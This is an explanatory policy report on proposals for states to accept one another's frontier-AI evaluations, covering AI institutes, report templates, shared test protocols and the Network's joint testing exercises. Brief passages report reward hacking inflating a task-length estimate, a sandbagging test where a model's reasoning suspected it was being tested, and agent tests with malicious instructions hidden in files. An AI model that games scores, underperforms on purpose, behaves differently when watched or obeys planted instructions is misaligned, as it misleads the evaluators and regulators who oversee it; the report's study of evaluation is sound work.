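# Proposals for states to accept each other's tests of frontier AI models

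## What it means for a state to accept another state's test

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The best-known ones come from a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell the same model in many countries. Several governments now run AI institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which test these models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. The European Union has also imposed legal duties on developers.

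One model may face much the same questions from several governments, each with its own methods. Marta Granados Hernández, a Google Public Policy Fellow writing for the think tank CEPA, warned in 2026 that companies could meet a patchwork of overlapping regimes if every government develops its own standards. One proposed remedy is reciprocal acceptance, under which each participating state counts evaluations done under another's authority towards its own requirements. Acceptance can be narrow or broad. A government might accept only the layout of a foreign report, or it might let a model onto its market because another government has approved it.

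### From access to decision

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an institute might test whether a new model could help a criminal break into a company's computer network.

The institute first needs access to the model, preferably before its public release. The public version may not be enough, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

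The evaluators then choose a question and a test protocol, the written procedure that sets the tasks, settings, elicitation and scoring. France's institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start with the decision their work will inform and ask which results would change it, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a summary of recent work by several institutes.

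Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing budget and other effort that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. With one attempt and no tools, a model may fail at a break-in that it would manage with fifty attempts and a working command line. UK AISI has pointed to earlier testing exercises in which small changes in method had a large effect on the results. Evaluators also have to decide how to score a run, including whether reaching an outer server counts as partial success and whether the model failed or the test software crashed. They keep logs of each run partly to help them make these decisions.

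The report comes next, and it rarely contains everything. Canada's institute has argued that evaluators should state their purpose and methods openly but withhold hazardous details, such as test sets on biological weapons or cyberattack. Publishing those details could help attackers, and the questions could end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Institutes may also withhold information from one another. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) expected some reluctance to share elicitation techniques, because others could use them to build more powerful systems. They also thought that developers might agree to fewer voluntary tests if they knew the results would be shared with other institutes. A foreign official who has only the public report must take some of the evidence on trust.

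Finally, someone must act on the findings, and under a voluntary arrangement that is usually the developer. Granados Hernández reports for CEPA that before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users develop biological weapons, and that none remained at release. A regulator with legal powers would instead compare the findings with a legal requirement, then allow the model, ask for more evidence or refuse it.

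### Where a second state could rely on the first

A second state can enter this chain at several points. The later it enters, the more of the earlier work it has to trust rather than repeat.

| What the second state accepts | Work it avoids | Work it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The report's format | Asking the developer for a separate set of documents | Judge the method, the evaluator and the findings |
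| The test protocol | Designing its own test | Run the test, or check that someone else ran it properly |
| The evaluator's competence | Vetting the evaluator itself | Read and judge each report |
| The test result | Repeating the test | Decide whether the risk is tolerable |
| The whole national regime | Examining the individual model | Check that the foreign regime still works |

A state can rely on another in one of these ways without relying on it in the others. For example, a regulator might respect UK AISI's staff and still think a particular protocol too easy. The test result is the hardest item to accept by itself, because it depends on the protocol, the elicitation and the evaluator's competence.

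How much a second state can rely on a test also depends on whether the model succeeded or failed. If evaluators report that a model broke into the test network, and they can produce the logs, the second state has strong evidence whatever it thinks of their general skill. A report that the model failed is strong evidence only if they tried hard to make it succeed, but a developer would most want other states to accept reports of failure.

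A test result also depends on what the evaluators tested. Singapore's institute distinguishes testing a model from testing an AI system, which includes the model and the tools, data and setting in which people use it. UK AISI reports a consensus among institutes that evaluators should test systems, but no settled view on how. A company might sell a model as a chatbot in one country and as an agent with access to email and payments in another. An evaluation of the chatbot would then be of little use to the second country.

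A state can accept another state's test result without accepting the decision based on it. Two regulators can agree that a model gives a novice some help with a cyberattack, yet one may permit the model and the other refuse it because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Adan and colleagues called the acceptable level of risk more a normative question than an empirical one, so they would have kept it out of the institutes' joint work.

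### Similar rules, compatible methods and acceptance

Discussions of international testing often treat several different relationships between states as one. John Howell and Stephanie Ifayemi of Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that works with companies, academics and civil society groups, draw a useful distinction in *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*. They use "policy interoperability" for the similarity of provisions in different policy frameworks, and "institutional interoperability" for how well the functions or operations of institutions line up. A high degree of institutional interoperability can allow institutions to cooperate or to recognise each other's work.

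Harmonised rules, where two states' laws place the same requirements on developers, are a form of policy interoperability. They make acceptance easier but do not guarantee it, since two states with identical laws could each insist on running their own test. Full harmonisation is also not strictly necessary. A state with stricter rules could accept a foreign result for the requirements that result covers and ask for further tests on the rest.

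Two institutes have compatible methods, a form of institutional interoperability, when they choose tasks, set computing budgets and score answers in ways that let an outsider compare their findings. Most existing cooperation between AI institutes aims at this. Reciprocal acceptance is also institutional but goes further, because each state must give the other's evaluation some effect in its own procedures. An acceptance agreement would formalize this in a text between states setting out which foreign evaluations they must accept and on what conditions.

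One-sided reliance fits neither of Howell and Ifayemi's terms very well. It requires no agreement, since an official in one country can read another country's evaluation and act on it. It probably describes much current practice. When Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous to release, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States to get access for a safety assessment, according to CEPA, and within a week it had published a warning about the model's ability to hack critical infrastructure. Other governments could use or ignore that warning, but they had no say in what the institute tested, and it did not have to tell them if its methods changed.

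### Who tests now, and with what legal force

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the US Commerce Department. It tests models by agreement with their developers. In May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated older ones. It also said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

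The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page of that name, its agreements remain voluntary and its evaluations concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also, according to the page, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. A foreign regulator that relied on the centre's results would be relying on a body charged with limiting such regulation.

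A separate US track began on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), suggested that developers consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release plans. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, explained in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the National Security Agency administers the order's classified benchmarks. This track is also voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause saying that the relevant section must not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

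Secrecy is as large an obstacle for a second state as the lack of legal force. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finalised its testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Foreign regulators therefore cannot judge the protocol, and presumably only close allies, if any, can see the classified benchmarks.

Questions have also arisen about CAISI's independence. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that White House officials had gained an informal line into the centre: its staff had received a request to report to a White House office, according to the version in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The agency's story, as it ran in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), added that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.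 That last point needs some qualification. On 24 November the centre requested public comment on a draft document, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" is the centre's abbreviation for super intelligence, and "uplift" means the extra ability that a person gains from using it.)

UK AISI has a longer public record than most institutes. It has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to give it access to models before release. But it has no more legal power than CAISI, and it cannot impose decisions on governments or companies, as Granados Hernández concedes in an otherwise admiring piece for CEPA.

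UK AISI's access to models also depends on decisions made outside Britain. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Less than three weeks later, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), in The Straits Times, reported that the administration had reversed itself. Reuters based both stories on reports by Politico and the Telegraph, so some details may be wrong. Even so, a third country that had planned to use UK AISI's results could have been left without any because of a US request.

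The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in a different legal position. Howell and Ifayemi note that its functions overlap significantly with those of the AI institutes, but that it also has a wide range of other functions and powers. Those powers come from the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. The Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand information, run its own evaluations and impose fines.

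### The Network, and the agreements now in force

All three bodies take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). Governments launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. The UK coordinates it in 2026. According to CEPA, China, Germany, Brazil and Israel have set up institutes since the launch. None of the four is a member, though Germany is represented through the EU.

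The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas of work in its mission statement: research, common practices for testing, shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Members have since run joint testing exercises. In July 2026 they met in Seoul as they completed their first guidance document, which UK AISI describes as support for third-party evaluators. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, making evaluations comparable, elicitation, and running and logging tests.

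The Network is not a regulator. Shortly before its launch, Adan and colleagues wrote that it was not a standard-setting body and was better thought of as a gathering of entities than as an entity itself. The Network's mission statement fits that description. In it, the members said that their work "may include" sharing results from domestic evaluations, "as appropriate", so each is free to share nothing and to disregard whatever it receives.

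As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement obliged one state to accept another's evaluation of a frontier model. The deals institutes have announced concern cooperation. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* describes a 2024 memorandum between the two countries on developing tests together, with plans for at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model and possible staff exchanges. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with the Australian AI Safety Institute* describes a later arrangement between the UK and Australia to work together on best practice and share research findings.

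An acceptance agreement between these three testers would be lopsided at present, because a foreign evaluation can count towards a legal requirement only where one exists. The AI Office could, in principle, let a UK AISI evaluation count towards what a developer must show under the AI Act. The British and American testing arrangements are voluntary, so they contain no matching duty that an AI Office evaluation could satisfy.

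## A common format for evaluation reports

In the least demanding proposal, states would agree on what an evaluation report must contain, but each would still judge the evaluation for itself. A common format could work even between a state with binding rules and one where testing is voluntary, because regulators would only need to be able to understand a foreign report, and no state would have to give it legal effect.

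### Christoph's minimum contents

Joel Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, made the case for such a format in February 2026. Christoph, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, wanted the EU AI Office to publish a template for evaluation summaries and the Network's members to agree on a "minimum contents" standard. The template has six fields:

- Model version: exactly which model the evaluators tested, since a developer may sell several under similar names.
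- Evaluator and access: who ran the test, what qualifies them, and what they could see. With black-box access they can only send prompts and read answers. With white-box access they can also inspect the model's inner workings, and grey-box access lies in between.
- Elicitation: which methods the evaluators used.
- Statistics: how they analysed the results, so that a reader can tell a real difference from luck.
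- Hazards covered: which dangers they tested for. A report with no bad news about biological weapons is no comfort if nobody looked.
- Limitations: the weaknesses of the test that the evaluators know about.

Christoph would also have red-teamers, who test a model by acting as attackers, disclose how long they had and what constraints they worked under.

A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then read the summary and decide whether the evaluation met the regulator's own threshold, without commissioning a duplicate evaluation. In Christoph's words, other jurisdictions could recognise results "without full mutual recognition". They would not have to harmonise their safety standards, and evaluators could keep using different methods.

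This is a modest kind of recognition, because a regulator that finds the report adequate can skip its own test but doesn't have to. Christoph also concedes that without agreed methodology standards, a regulator in Ottawa or Singapore could not easily reuse a report written for the AI Office. This is in some tension with the claim that a common format is enough. Probably the format lets a regulator quickly find out whether it can use a report, while shared methods make it more likely that it can.

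### The EU's Model Reports

The EU already has a document that could use this template. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers must prepare a Model Report for each model that may pose systemic risk. Christoph puts the threshold at 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) used in training. The AI Act treats that figure as a rough proxy for capability. These developers must also write a Safety and Security Framework, evaluate the model before release and report serious incidents.

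In the Model Report, the developer documents its evaluation methods, the conditions of any red-teaming, its assessment of systemic risks and its procedures for reporting incidents. Christoph worried that the AI Office might accept these reports in any form, that every other jurisdiction would then write its own template, and that a developer could have to prepare five different packages about one model.

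Even with a standard layout, the developer would still write the report, and it has an interest in making the model look good. Incident reports offer a partial check, because they can show where an evaluation missed something. A foreign regulator could compare what a developer predicted with what later happened, provided both countries classify incidents in compatible ways. Christoph therefore wanted the AI Office to align its incident categories with those of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries.

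### Reading a British result abroad

A recent British test shows why the fields matter. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to the institute's figures in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

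A regulator in another country who sees only the score of 12 out of 12 might conclude that any subscriber could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-defended company, and so refuse to allow the model. The test does not support that conclusion, but the regulator could not tell why from the score alone.

| Condition of the test | What a regulator might wrongly infer without knowing it |
|---|---|
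| The model's cyber safeguards were off | Customers can do the same with the public product |
| Automated protections ran, but no security team was watching | The model can get past a company's defenders |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | The model can get in from outside with no foothold |

The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter safeguards. The score therefore describes what the model can do if somebody removes or bypasses those safeguards. A regulator deciding on the public product would need a separate test of the safeguards. The score is probably a better guide to the more permissive version that OpenAI offers to approved security users.

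Because the test had no security team, it cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection on a live network. UK AISI says the setup error meant that the models effectively began like an intruder who already has a foothold, though they still had no login credentials. It plans to separate the two starting points in the next version, with one outside the network and one inside.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports further test conditions from the institute's technical paper. The evaluators turned off one Windows protection because it worked badly with the simulation, and the systems lacked the most recent security updates. The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or accumulated old software. A regulator worried about hospitals with ageing computers might therefore judge the test harder than reality, while one worried about a bank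 with round-the-clock monitoring might judge it easier.

A reader could also underestimate the models. UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", since a larger computing budget, better tools or a human helper might improve on it. It accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored zero, might have succeeded with more time or different prompting, so a regulator that approved Sol because of that score would be making a mistake too.

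Results from a small number of runs are easy to misread. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in all of twelve independent runs about once in twenty tries, so a perfect score does not prove near-certain success. Likewise, a model that failed all twelve could plausibly have a success rate of about a fifth. Costs are also easy to misread. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, led with the fastest run, which cost about $50, although the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

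UK AISI disclosed all these conditions, so a foreign official who read its technical paper would avoid most of the errors. But officials often work from summaries. A common format would keep the conditions next to the score.

### Four qualities of a good evaluation

A regulator with a complete report still has to know what to look for. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024), in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, proposed four qualities that standards for evaluations should promote. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.)

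The first is internal validity, which means that the result is true of the test setting and not caused by a flaw in the method. The paper cites an experiment with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, in which scores varied across ten runs with the same wording and structure. Reporting the score from a single run would not have shown that variation.

External validity is the extent to which a result holds outside the test. Meta assessed the safety of its Llama 3 model by checking whether it would comply with requests for harmful content. But users could cheaply remove the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it a little further), and Meta's evaluations did not account for this. Paskov and colleagues therefore consider the result a weak guide to the real risk.

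An evaluation is reproducible if the same data, code and conditions give consistent results. To make their evaluations reproducible, evaluators would have to release their code and data securely and record details such as the hardware and software they used. To reproduce the Zero Energy result, a second team would need a copy of the network, including the setup error.

Portability means that different institutions can run and assess an evaluation on their own systems without much extra engineering. This requires shared tools such as Inspect, UK AISI's software for testing models, which other evaluators can use. Even a well-completed report cannot make an evaluation portable without them.

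The RAND proposal covers much more than a template. Paskov and colleagues wanted a task force of independent researchers, within the institutions created by the AI Act, to update the standards regularly, vet outside evaluators and audit their work. Christoph draws on the four qualities for the template and would pair it with AEF-1, a standard for how third-party evaluators operate.

### OpenAI's list and the Appia Foundation

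Developers have also proposed what reports should contain. In May 2026 OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* set out what outside evaluators should disclose when they test models that can carry out long tasks with tools. Under the playbook, evaluators should first state the claim they are testing, which could be about how systems compare, the most a model can do, or how well its safeguards work. They should then describe the tasks and the system tested, including its settings, tools, safeguards and "harness", the software around a model that manages its tools and memory. They should also report the budget of time, money and attempts, the elicitation methods, and their checks for anything that could distort the score.

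The budget can change a result considerably. In an earlier UK AISI cyber test that OpenAI cites, letting a model process ten times as much text improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. OpenAI argues that evaluators should describe such a score as performance under that budget, and should report the expected cost of each success where they can. The cost matters because a model that rarely succeeds may still be dangerous if attempts are cheap.

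Checks for distorted results matter just as much. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Christoph's six fields do not specifically include this check, so a report could satisfy them and still give the higher figure. OpenAI's list omits the evaluator's credentials and statistical tests, both of which a foreign regulator would want.

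The following month, OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* argued that different organisations now build the models, the infrastructure and the applications. If third parties checked each against shared standards, it said, they would produce "clearer and more reusable evidence". National institutes such as CAISI could develop common methods and recognise evidence they trusted, and governments would have a shared technical basis for acting together. OpenAI would benefit directly from answering the same questions fewer times. It can also point to its testing with CAISI and UK AISI, which it says led to concrete improvements in its systems.

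The company helped to found the Appia Foundation for this purpose. The Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source software, announced Appia on 17 June 2026. Appia will turn broad international standards into specific criteria that an assessor can check, and publish the criteria openly. Under its design, if a developer shows that its model meets the relevant criteria, a company building a product on that model can reuse the evidence and assess only its own part. A test of the model alone still cannot replace a test of the finished system.

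Appia's 13 initial members are all companies. Siemens, Schneider Electric, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Ericsson and Arm come from industry and electronics, Mastercard from payments, and Nemko, Naaia and Armilla AI from testing, compliance and insurance. The other three, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, develop frontier models, so they will have a say in criteria that might one day cover their own products. Nemko Digital, part of Nemko, describes conformity with the criteria as "a technical result, not a legal status", so each jurisdiction would still decide whether the result satisfied its law.

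### Poor tests and missing details

Meta could have truthfully filled in all six of Christoph's fields for its Llama 3 evaluation. An expert would have noticed that the evaluators had not tried removing the safeguards, but a less experienced reader would have been reassured by the complete form and the result. Paskov and colleagues warn that standards can create a "false sense of security". That danger is presumably greatest in countries without an AI institute, which also have the most to gain from reading other people's reports.

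Evaluators can list only the limitations they have noticed. UK AISI found its setup error, but an institute that missed a similar one could file a complete and honest report that still misled readers.

Even with full disclosure, regulators may also reasonably disagree about a result. Apollo Research, another evaluator, tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test. Some regulators might therefore discount good behaviour that others would accept as evidence.

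Secrecy further limits the format. OpenAI makes its disclosure list "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns", which is reasonable for hazardous details, but a foreign regulator may need those details. If evaluators withhold the tasks in a biological weapons test, for example, the regulator cannot tell whether the tasks were hard enough. If OpenAI had treated the state of its safeguards as confidential, readers of the Zero Energy result could not have known whether the score applied to the public product.

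Paskov and colleagues favour secure sharing of data and code, which would let a trusted regulator see more than the public does. The receiving state would have to protect the material, and the developer would have to trust it with trade secrets. It would be easier to make evaluators mark and explain each omission. The foreign regulator would then at least know what to ask for, though the evaluator could still refuse.

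## Shared test protocols and joint testing exercises

Two evaluators can each write a complete and honest report on the same model and still produce scores that nobody can compare, because they tested it differently. If institutes agreed on a shared test protocol beforehand, their scores would be comparable, and a regulator could treat a foreign score as roughly what its own institute would have found. The Network's members have tried this in three joint exercises. The models they used are long out of date, but the lessons about method still apply.

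### What a protocol has to fix

Before comparing scores, two institutes need to have settled at least eight things:

- Task set: the same tasks, in the same wording and language.
- Model version: the exact release and the company hosting it. Some hosts compress a model to run it more cheaply, which can weaken it.
- Sampling settings: chiefly temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.
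- Tools: whether the model can run code, for example, or search the internet.
- Token budget: how much text the model may process on each task. A token is a word or part of a word.
- Number of attempts: how many times the model tries each task.
- Scoring rule: who or what marks the answers, and whether one success in ten attempts counts as a solved task or as 10%.
- Failed runs: whether a run that crashes counts against the model, gets repeated or drops out of the total.

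Evaluators don't have to hold all of these constant in every test. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators always to score answers in the same way, but to decide how strictly to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test. If they want to find the most that each model can do, identical prompts can mislead, because a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly. A protocol for testing dangerous abilities should therefore probably fix how hard evaluators try to draw out those abilities rather than the exact wording of the prompts.

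### One model, two scores

Suppose two institutes give the same model the same 200 hacking tasks, and their tests differ only in how many tokens they allow per task (the numbers here are invented). Institute A allows 500,000, and the model solves 84 tasks, or 42%. Institute B allows 2 million, and the model solves 110, or 55%.

The gap is 13 percentage points. Its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

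√(0.42 × 0.58 / 200 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 200) ≈ 0.050

The 95% interval is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 to 23 points. It excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The institutes differed only in their token budgets, so the gap comes from the method. A regulator who refused any model that scored above 50% would allow this one based on A's result but refuse it based on B's.

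The institutes could check this from their logs. If 25 of B's 110 successes took more than A's budget of 500,000 tokens, B would have scored 85 out of 200, or 42.5%, on that budget, and the two scores would nearly match.

This formula treats the two sets of results as independent. Because both institutes used the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would normally give a narrower interval, but the institutes would have to share their results for each task. A separate NIST publication, AI 800-3, proposes a more elaborate statistical model that often measures uncertainty more precisely, and illustrates it with 22 frontier models on three standard tests.

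### The 2024 pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the Network's pilot in October and November 2024 (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). They tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on three public benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GSM8K consists of school maths problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions with no answer, and MMMLU covers fourteen languages.

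On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but Singapore's score was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The institutes shared their code and logs and traced the difference to token limits and to parsing, the step in which software extracts the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%, so its first score alone would have understated the model's performance.

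The institutes' scores differed more on SQuAD2.0, and debugging could not close the gap. The US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions, while the other two used basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 for the US, 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK, on a scale that combines how much of an answer is right with how much of the right answer it contains. The approaches were all defensible but measured slightly different things. The institutes found that they understood the model better when they reported the spread of scores across prompting strategies.

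Only the US institute ran MMMLU. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but all the worked examples were in English. Members concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, and the Network published the results in February 2025. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, in which a user tries to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

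Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that human reviewers found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. These figures come from a single run per language, so small differences between languages mean little.

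The scoring results matter more for a shared protocol. Another language model marked every answer, and people checked its marks. They disagreed with it on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. The most common disagreement was over answers in which the tested model opened with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The tested model explained what such a test needs and suggested consulting a professional. The automated judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it enabled the act. If one state relied on automated marking and another on people, their scores for the same Japanese answers could differ by up to 19 percentage points.

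The right answer to a test prompt can also depend on national law. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese results, found that some prompts about misuse made no sense under Canadian law. One concerned the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which expired in Canada in 2016. States using an identical protocol could therefore still need different marking guides.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, in which the UK ran Mistral Large on a French benchmark and on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. This time members agreed on the prompts beforehand. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), that made the review faster than in the pilot, where much of the work had gone into explaining differences afterwards.

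### Agents

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents, models that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. The published list of participants includes Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK. The United States is not listed, though the testers used a version of Cybench from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Singapore led a set of tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks and the other on about 23%. The two automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in roughly 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

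Some of the safe results were probably accidental. In some tasks, the testers hid malicious instructions in a file or web page that the agent had to read, and both models resisted them better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers saw many more failed tool calls in Farsi and suspected that the models were just worse at following hidden instructions in that language. They expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their capabilities improved. A protocol therefore has to distinguish a model that refuses from one that tries and fails. Otherwise, a state may accept a reassuring result that won't hold for the model's next version.

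UK AISI led the cybersecurity tests, which it ran with two other members, Australia and the EU AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) describes the EU AI Office's part. The three members tested two open models, labelled E and F, on the 40 Cybench challenges and 79 easier ones from the Intercode benchmark. They all started with the same settings: a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and tools for running code and system commands. They then changed one setting at a time.

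The choice of benchmark affected the score more than any setting did. With the standard prompt, Model E succeeded in about two thirds of its attempts on Intercode and about a tenth of those on Cybench.

The scoring rule could also matter a great deal. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. All 45 would count as solved if the rule required only one success in ten attempts, but an average would give only partial credit. Uncertainty about the score shrank over the first five attempts but changed little over the next five.

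Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues showed this partly by counting how many attempts would have succeeded with smaller budgets, as in the invented example above. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but mostly because it repeated unproductive steps, so the high rate did not show that the budget was too small.

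Taking away a tool lowered scores only slightly, because the agents found workarounds, such as running system commands from inside Python. But the workarounds used many more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model F used 120 times as many on Intercode. Two institutes with different tools might therefore get similar scores with a high token limit but very different ones with a low limit.

One model performed worse at higher temperatures, and the other barely changed. The model that declined is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the list of key findings and in UK AISI's summary. An official who relied on the summary would have attributed the decline to the wrong model.

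Finally, many failures involved problems with the test environment. A keyword search found signs of faults such as missing files or lost connections in 40% of Model F's failed Intercode runs and 13% of Model E's. One task told the agent to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues suggest that evaluators consider leaving out tasks where such faults repeatedly cause failure. If only one of two institutes did so, their totals would no longer match.

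Some members have also run tests in pairs. Korea and Singapore checked whether agents could do customer service and office tasks without leaking data, as Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes.

### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the Network published eight areas of consensus and five open questions, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed, among other things, that evaluators should state their objective in advance, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and include estimates of uncertainty. They left these questions open:

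- Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm?
- What should evaluators put first when time and money are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they withhold?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test whole AI systems and not just models?

The question about templates is directly relevant to Christoph's common format. Members thought templates were useful but could not agree on how much freedom to leave evaluators. In July, UK AISI summarised individual members' answers on priorities, disclosure and systems, but not on risk models or templates.

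The Network's best-practice document followed in July 2026, and much of its advice addresses problems from the joint exercises. It advises evaluators to try out a few tasks first, check automated marking against human judgement, and keep full logs with the model version, host and settings. It also advises them to tune their prompts on one part of the task set and take the final score from another, typically the remaining 20–30%. Otherwise they risk tailoring the prompts to the questions they report on, which the Network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

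The document covers only existing automated tests, mainly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out safeguard testing, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, and refers evaluators elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents. Regulators worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would want most of what it leaves out. Members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

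The Network borrowed heavily from an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. CAISI released it in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network's document follows the first two closely and takes its design principles (comparability, external validity and cost control) from the draft. It refers readers to the draft for detail at nearly every step. The Network's contribution is mostly practical advice for third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation, for which it also draws on British and Singaporean guidance.

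This gives members a common starting point, but it also makes them depend on a text that one government can revise alone. The July document still links to the initial draft. NIST presents the practices as voluntary, and they may need more work before regulators can rely on them. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to address evaluation for certification, which is close to how an acceptance agreement would use the NIST text.

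### Dividing the work between the EU and the UK

Institutes with compatible methods could also divide the testing between them. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sets out options for the EU AI Office and UK AISI. The two bodies could collaborate on a joint task, coordinate by adapting their work to each other's, communicate without expecting each other to change anything, or work separately.

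| Stage | Collaborate | Coordinate | Communicate | Work separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
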